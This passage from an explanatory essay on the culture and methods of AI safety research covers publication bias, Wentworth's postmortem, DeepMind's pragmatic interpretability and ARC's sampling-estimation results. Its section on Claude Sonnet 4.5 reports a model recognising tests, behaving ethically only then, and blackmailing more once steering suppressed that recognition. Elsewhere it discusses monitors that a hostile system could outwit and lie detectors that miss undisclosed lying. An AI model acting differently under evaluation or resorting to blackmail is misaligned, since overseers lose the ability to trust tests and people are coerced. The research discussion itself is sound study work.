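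Academics distrusted safety researchers too. Krueger told Transformer that until recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Saphra compared their suspicion to what people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". A community may stop submitting papers to people who think it is a cult, which makes it look more like one. Some of the field's isolation therefore began with academics' distrust.

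Insiders also criticize each other sharply. Since at least 2023, some people worried about AI catastrophe have questioned whether mechanistic interpretability will do much to prevent one. But internal disputes test only the assumptions that people inside the field don't share. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% may argue fiercely with someone who puts it at 99%, but neither has any reason to make the best case for 0.1%. The study that paired worried forecasters with sceptics included that case only because its organizers sought out sceptics.

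### What companies hold back

Researchers at AI companies face a different restriction, which does not depend on effective altruism. According to Transformer, from around 2022 companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind tightened their control over what staff could publish, as they began to sell products. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembers being fairly well protected from commercial pressure but thinks such protection would be harder to get now. The former employee who described OpenAI's internal review of papers said the review also affected which projects people were willing to start, since few want to spend months on something they may never publish.

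Suppose a company's researchers complete 20 studies, ten reassuring and ten worrying, and the company releases nine of the reassuring ones and four of the worrying ones. Half of the completed studies were worrying, but only 4 of the 13 released studies are, or 31%. If researchers also avoid projects that they expect the company to block, even inspecting every finished study would miss part of the problem. Inviting more critics wouldn't correct this, because they can't review unreleased studies. Protecting staff who publish unwelcome results would help, and so would giving outsiders enough access to run the same tests.

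This bias does not necessarily cancel out any tendency in the community to read ambiguous behaviour as alarming. A company might suppress a well-supported finding about its product while an outside group exaggerates a weak one about scheming, and the public would then be wrong about both.

Moving research into conferences would not necessarily free it from commercial influence. In *Introduction for the special issue*, written for the issue that included Ahmed's paper, Burrell and Metcalf (2024) argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what people can say in mainstream computer science publications. On this point, they are as critical of the mainstream as of AI safety.

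### Whether other fields look less closed

Most of these complaints would also apply to ordinary academic fields. Transformer notes that academics marry each other so often that they have a name, the "two-body problem", for the difficulty of finding two jobs in one place. Nguyen thinks some academic subdisciplines are echo chambers. Mainstream machine learning researchers once neglected language research much as the forums did. In an earlier analysis, Saphra found that at a leading 2020 conference, over three times as many papers cited the main computer vision conference as cited any of the main language conferences.

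In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller studied who wrote papers with whom at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Their sample was 6,442 papers on AI safety or on AI ethics, which deals with present harms such as discrimination. They report that 83% of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers.

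The overall figure is higher than either field's because a collaboration between the fields counts once in the total but lowers the percentage for both. For every 100 such collaborations, there were about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics:

Safety: 277 / (277 + 100) ≈ 73.5%

Ethics: 214 / (214 + 100) ≈ 68.2%

Overall: (277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) ≈ 83%

If the same researchers had chosen collaborators without regard to field, about half of the collaborations would have stayed within a single field. The separation is therefore real, but ethics researchers collaborate within their own field almost as much as safety researchers do. Ethics researchers look more closed when measured by where they publish. In Silva and Oduro's data, roughly a third of recent ethics papers appeared at specialist ethics conferences, compared with only 3% of safety papers. But the safety community's own specialist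 venues are its forums, which neither study covered. Co-authorship is also a poor measure of criticism, since people can read and attack each other's work without writing a paper together.

The comparison also depends on who counts as an AI safety researcher. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, discuss a simple definition under which any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI is AI safety. Ethics researchers would then be insiders, and their long dispute with people who worry about extinction would be evidence of vigorous internal debate. Under the narrower definition that Silva and Oduro used, the same dispute is between insiders and outsiders.

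Even if AI safety is no more closed to outside criticism than neighbouring fields, it may be too closed for the decisions that depend on it. If literary scholars ignore a rival school for 20 years, few people outside the subject suffer. Navaie thinks safety researchers should aim for the standards of aviation, where designers must show that catastrophic failures are extremely rare before an aircraft enters service. Alignment researchers can't demonstrate such low failure rates, because they lack aviation's long record of past failures. They could still have independent people check the evidence, as aviation does, but those people would need the time, money and access to models that outsiders now often lack.

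## Whether easily measured work displaces the hard problem

Measurable results are the easiest for outsiders to check, but some alignment researchers think the field already values such results too highly. They believe researchers have given up on the hard, abstract problem at the centre of the subject to work on whatever they can test quickly, which is nearly the opposite of the fault Cegłowski described.

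### Looking where the light is

Social scientists use the term "streetlight effect" for the habit of searching where it is easiest to look. The name comes from an old joke about a drunk man who dropped his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there.

Starting under the lamp can be sensible. Suppose a man thinks there is a 10% chance that his keys are under the lamp and a 90% chance that they are in the park. Ten minutes of searching has a 95% chance of finding them if they are under the lamp, but only a 5% chance if they are in the park, where it is dark. He should begin under the lamp, because he has a 9.5% chance of finding them there, compared with 4.5% in the park. If he finds nothing, the chance that the keys are under the lamp falls to about 0.6%, and he should move to the park rather than search the same patch again just because it is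 well lit.

### Wentworth's postmortem

In December 2024, the independent alignment researcher John Wentworth applied the joke to his own field in a LessWrong post, "The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem, and What To Do About It". He had given up hope that researchers would settle on good methods and then make rapid progress. He thought most of them had chosen problems because they were easy, not because humanity's survival might depend on solving them.

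Wentworth put most of the blame on selection. People who take on a hard problem often have nothing to show for it after a year or two, while people who choose an easier one have results that help them get money and jobs. He also thought that people who get stuck on a hard problem find this unpleasant and persuade themselves that something easier matters just as much. He proposed recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc, who might make progress where there is no standard method.

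He largely assumed that the field was working on the wrong problems, and said he wasn't trying to convince people who disagreed. But this is the most disputed step, because an easy problem is the wrong one only if solving it wouldn't be enough. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) guessed that there was a 20–30% chance that existing methods would break down before AI became broadly superhuman. He leads a theoretical research group and thinks the field undervalues such work, but he also thinks most alignment researchers should be trying to understand how present training methods behave. If he is right, the field needs some people working on the hard problem, but those studying present methods aren't wasting their time.

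The argument about selection is more convincing. Suppose 100 newcomers split evenly between easy and hard problems, and after two years 40 of those working on easy problems have results, but only five of those working on hard ones do. If funders support only people with results, 40 of the remaining 45 researchers (89%) will be working on easy problems, even though nobody has changed their mind. One member of the community has described promising people who wanted to do theory but took other work because that was where the jobs were.

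Still, some institutions support theory. The training programme MATS has a track for mathematical and philosophical problems that experiments alone may not solve, and Britain's AI Security Institute has funded theoretical work at Christiano's organization.

Flinching is much harder to detect, because someone who abandons a hard problem may be avoiding discomfort or may have sensibly concluded that their approach was hopeless. MIRI dropped its main line of research only after years of work, which doesn't look much like flinching. Researchers could make the difference clearer by writing down in advance how little progress would make them stop.

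String theory illustrates a problem with Wentworth's view of talent. String theorists had all the technical skill he could want, but they still couldn't find out whether their theory described the world. Judgement, persistence and free time are also scarce. If a researcher's success depends on multiplying these by ability, doubling ability achieves almost nothing for someone whose judgement is close to zero.

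### Opposite accounts of what attracts able people

Cegłowski's followers say that talented people drift towards problems that reward reasoning alone, while Wentworth says that they leave such problems for work that gives quick results. The two attractions can't both be the strongest influence on the same people at the same time.

Researchers at Google DeepMind agree with Cegłowski's followers on this point. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), they write that interpretability researchers, including themselves, are strongly biased towards "fancy" and intellectually satisfying techniques. They expect curiosity-driven basic science to attract more people than its value justifies, because many researchers like it best.

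Both accounts could be true at different stages of a career. A taste for puzzles may bring people into the field, and the need for a salary may then push them towards measurable work. But someone who accepts both charges could dismiss theory as an escape from reality and experiments as a choice to study whatever is easy to measure. That argument fails Buterin's test, because it condemns the field whatever research its members do. To pass, each side would have to say in advance what mix of research would prove it wrong.

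### The case against reasoning only about the limit

In 2022, more than two years before Wentworth's post, some safety researchers criticized colleagues for considering only an all-powerful AI system and rejecting any safety measure it could defeat. They pointed out that if the attacker's abilities grow without limit, the defender's may too, because people may have powerful AI systems to monitor other AI systems. The gap in ability between the monitoring systems and the monitored ones therefore matters more than how capable either is.

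They recommended thinking more like computer security engineers, who rarely expect perfect protection but make attacks steadily harder. Small improvements can matter a great deal. If a system's reliability rises from 99.9% to 99.99% per task, its chance of completing 1,000 tasks without a failure rises from 37% to 90%.

They also complained that the work gave too little feedback. Someone trying to prove a hypothetical superintelligence safe doesn't know what kind of system it will be, so can hardly tell whether the work is making progress. The critics start from the same premise, but here people inside the field gave it as a reason to choose different problems.

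The reliability calculation assumes that failures happen at random, but a hostile system much cleverer than its monitors would look for the one task in 10,000 on which they fail. The same researchers accepted that nobody should expect to restrain a system far more intelligent than all others, and concluded that people should avoid creating one. That advice is sensible, but it doesn't cover the case Wentworth worries about most, in which someone creates one anyway.

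### How a proxy task is chosen

The team at Google DeepMind changed course partly because it was disappointed with its earlier work. It had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely, and spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. Researchers scored each autoencoder by how accurately it reproduced a model's internal activity and how few parts it used. The scores improved, but nobody knew how good a score had to be for an autoencoder to be useful.

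The team learned more by testing sparse autoencoders on a practical task. It had predicted that a detector built from interpretable parts would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary detector, and this mostly proved false. Sparse autoencoders were good at revealing unexpected things inside a model, but simpler methods usually did better when researchers already knew what they were looking for.

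Wentworth and Cegłowski could both cite this episode as an example. The technique was elegant and gave researchers a number they could keep improving. They fooled themselves because the number had no clear connection to anything they wanted.

Nanda and colleagues now try to prevent this with proxy tasks. They start with something they want to be able to do with future AI systems, narrow it to a more manageable goal, and look for a task on a current model that they could clearly fail. If success at the task wouldn't make them believe they were closer to the goal, they choose another. They try simple methods first and limit open-ended exploration to a fixed period, ideally about two weeks. By the end, they should have a prediction they can check.

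### A test that measured the wrong thing

Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 show how a proxy can mislead. On the company's existing alignment tests, the rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. But the model had become much better at recognizing tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it thought it was in one. The results were therefore measuring its ability to recognize tests.

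Researchers want to stop future models from acting differently when they are being evaluated. They can't experiment on future models, so as a proxy they take a current model that recognizes tests and suppress that recognition.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic did this by steering, which means changing a model's internal activity while it works. They used a pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern of activity associated with being tested, then subtracted it. The misbehaviour rate rose to about 8%. This simple method worked at least as well as sparse autoencoders, which researchers had spent years developing.

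The 8% figure could also mislead. The pattern might include ideas connected with misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it would have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Nanda and colleagues doubt that this happened but think researchers must check for it. Several other patterns stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it resort to blackmail, so the result depends partly on which pattern researchers choose. If they searched for the pattern that produced the most misbehaviour, the result would be nearly meaningless. They need to choose the pattern by how well it suppresses recognition of tests, and look at the misbehaviour only afterwards.

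This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim for it. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that mostly supports DeepMind's change of direction, describes this as a risk throughout the approach. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write something like "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a test full of such admissions and still miss every model that lies without admitting it.

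Lindsey's team started with a question rather than a proxy task. They wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking that people were really using it, and found that the model blackmailed more. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for confirming a discovery but not especially helpful for making one. DeepMind's main example is therefore also evidence for research driven by curiosity, though Nanda and colleagues point out that Lindsey's team has unusually good judgement and early access to new models.

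### Whether proxy tasks crowd out understanding

In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, objected that asking how research will pay off within ten years steers people away from deep discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Ngo thought that much of the field no longer aimed to solve alignment, and that "everyone sure seems to have given up". Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements, and that many people think such improvements can substantially reduce the risk from AI.

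Ngo's examples are a better argument for following curiosity than for theorizing without evidence. Newton and Darwin didn't know what their work would be good for, but both had plenty of observations to explain. DeepMind's team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though its members disagree about how many. They mainly insist that these researchers eventually check what they think they have understood.

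*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises a stronger objection, that researchers can't pursue both understanding and a better score because they end up putting the score first. There was little sign of this at the end of 2025. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that 30 to 60 people worked full-time on pragmatic interpretability, while Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda for 80,000 Hours, put the number working on mechanistic interpretability as a whole in the hundreds. Nanda's team also thought that most of the field still favoured basic science. But the change had been public for only a few weeks, and DeepMind's example may since have drawn others away from basic science.

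### What a theorist could show

Nobody can show today that a superintelligence would be safe, but theorists can produce results that other people can judge. They can prove theorems, though a correct theorem may have nothing to do with real AI systems. They can also predict how a trained network will behave before anyone runs it, or devise a method and compare it with the simplest alternative.

Christiano's organization, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), used to work on a problem that was hard to judge in any of these ways. Suppose a company trains a model to predict what a security camera will show, and a burglar tampers with the camera. The model may predict normal footage even though it represents the tampering internally. ARC wanted a way to extract this information from the model, a problem called eliciting latent knowledge, which Wentworth also used as an example. *My Trip to the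 Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes the idea as philosophically sensible but hard to turn into experiments on current models.

ARC has since set itself a more concrete goal. People normally estimate how often a network does something by random sampling, which means running it on many random inputs and counting. ARC wants to estimate this from the network's internal structure, at least as accurately and with the same amount of computing. It doesn't expect people to understand the explanation behind each estimate, which may be as large and baffling as the network itself, so an algorithm would use it instead.

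Sampling is simple but hard to beat, except at finding rare behaviour. If a model does something disastrous once in a million uses, 10,000 test runs have a 99% chance of missing it. Knowing how the model works could narrow the search. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* compares this to opening a combination lock when you know the first digit is 8, which leaves a tenth of the combinations to try.

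In *Competing with sampling*, an ARC researcher wrote that the organization made faster progress in 2025 than at any time since 2022, and attributed this mostly to its more specific goal. This is ARC's own judgement of its work, but it counts somewhat against Wentworth's emphasis on talent, because ARC already employed able mathematicians and a clearer target seems to have helped them.

### Success with random networks

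Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, beat sampling on one kind of network. They took simple layered networks with random weights and estimated each network's average output over random inputs. Running one input through a network with *n* neurons in each layer takes about *n*² operations, and reducing the average squared error to ε² takes about 1/ε² inputs. Their method doesn't run any inputs through the network. It starts with a statistical description of the inputs, including their averages and how they vary together, and calculates how each layer changes that description. Ignoring constants, the costs are:

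Sampling: *n*² / ε² operations

ARC's method: *n* / ε² operations

The new method therefore needs *n* times fewer operations. Wu and colleagues proved this for networks with a fixed number of layers and a certain class of mathematical functions between them, for cases where the estimate has to be fairly precise. They then tested the method on more ordinary networks with 256 neurons per layer. For the same number of operations, its squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's in networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller in networks with four. In networks with eight, the most elaborate version of the method did worse than sampling.

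The method was especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. It estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%, using about as much computing as 5,700 samples. That many samples would almost always have contained no cases.

Wu and colleagues also tested the theory behind the method. According to their analysis, removing two particular corrections should stop the error from shrinking as networks get wider. They removed the corrections, and the error stopped shrinking.

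### Failure with a small trained network

Trained networks are much harder to analyse than random ones, because training gives their weights structure. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of tiny trained networks that ARC researchers have tried to explain. Some of the networks find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

| Size of network | Length of list | Accuracy | ARC's result |
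|---|---|---|---|
| 10 parameters | 2 numbers | Over 99.99% | Fully explained |
| 32 parameters | 3 numbers | 98.5% | More or less explained, and roughly matched sampling |
| 432 parameters | 10 numbers | 95.3% | Not adequately explained |

ARC calculated from the weights of the smallest network that it should make a mistake about once in 13,000 lists, very close to the measured rate. In the largest of the three, researchers worked out roughly what five of the 16 hidden neurons do. One tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest. They used the idea to build a 99% accurate network by hand, but they couldn't explain why the trained one is right 95.3% of the time. Anyone can estimate that figure to within about 0.2 percentage points by running the network on 10,000 random lists.

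ARC's theory had met its standard for some random networks but not for a trained network with 432 parameters, and the largest language models have trillions. ARC could end up focusing on random networks because the mathematics is easiest there, even though the dangerous systems will be trained. Wu and colleagues name trained networks as a key challenge, and ARC has publicly challenged other researchers to match sampling on the 432-parameter network. It has also started an open contest to improve its methods for random networks.

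Even while recruiting for ARC, Christiano gave it only about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. He thought it very likely that every regularity in a network's behaviour has an explanation, but less than 50% likely that finding such explanations is feasible. He also called ARC's approach a "specific and falsifiable technical bet", and said that if it was going to fail, there was a significant chance that ARC would find out within six to 12 months.
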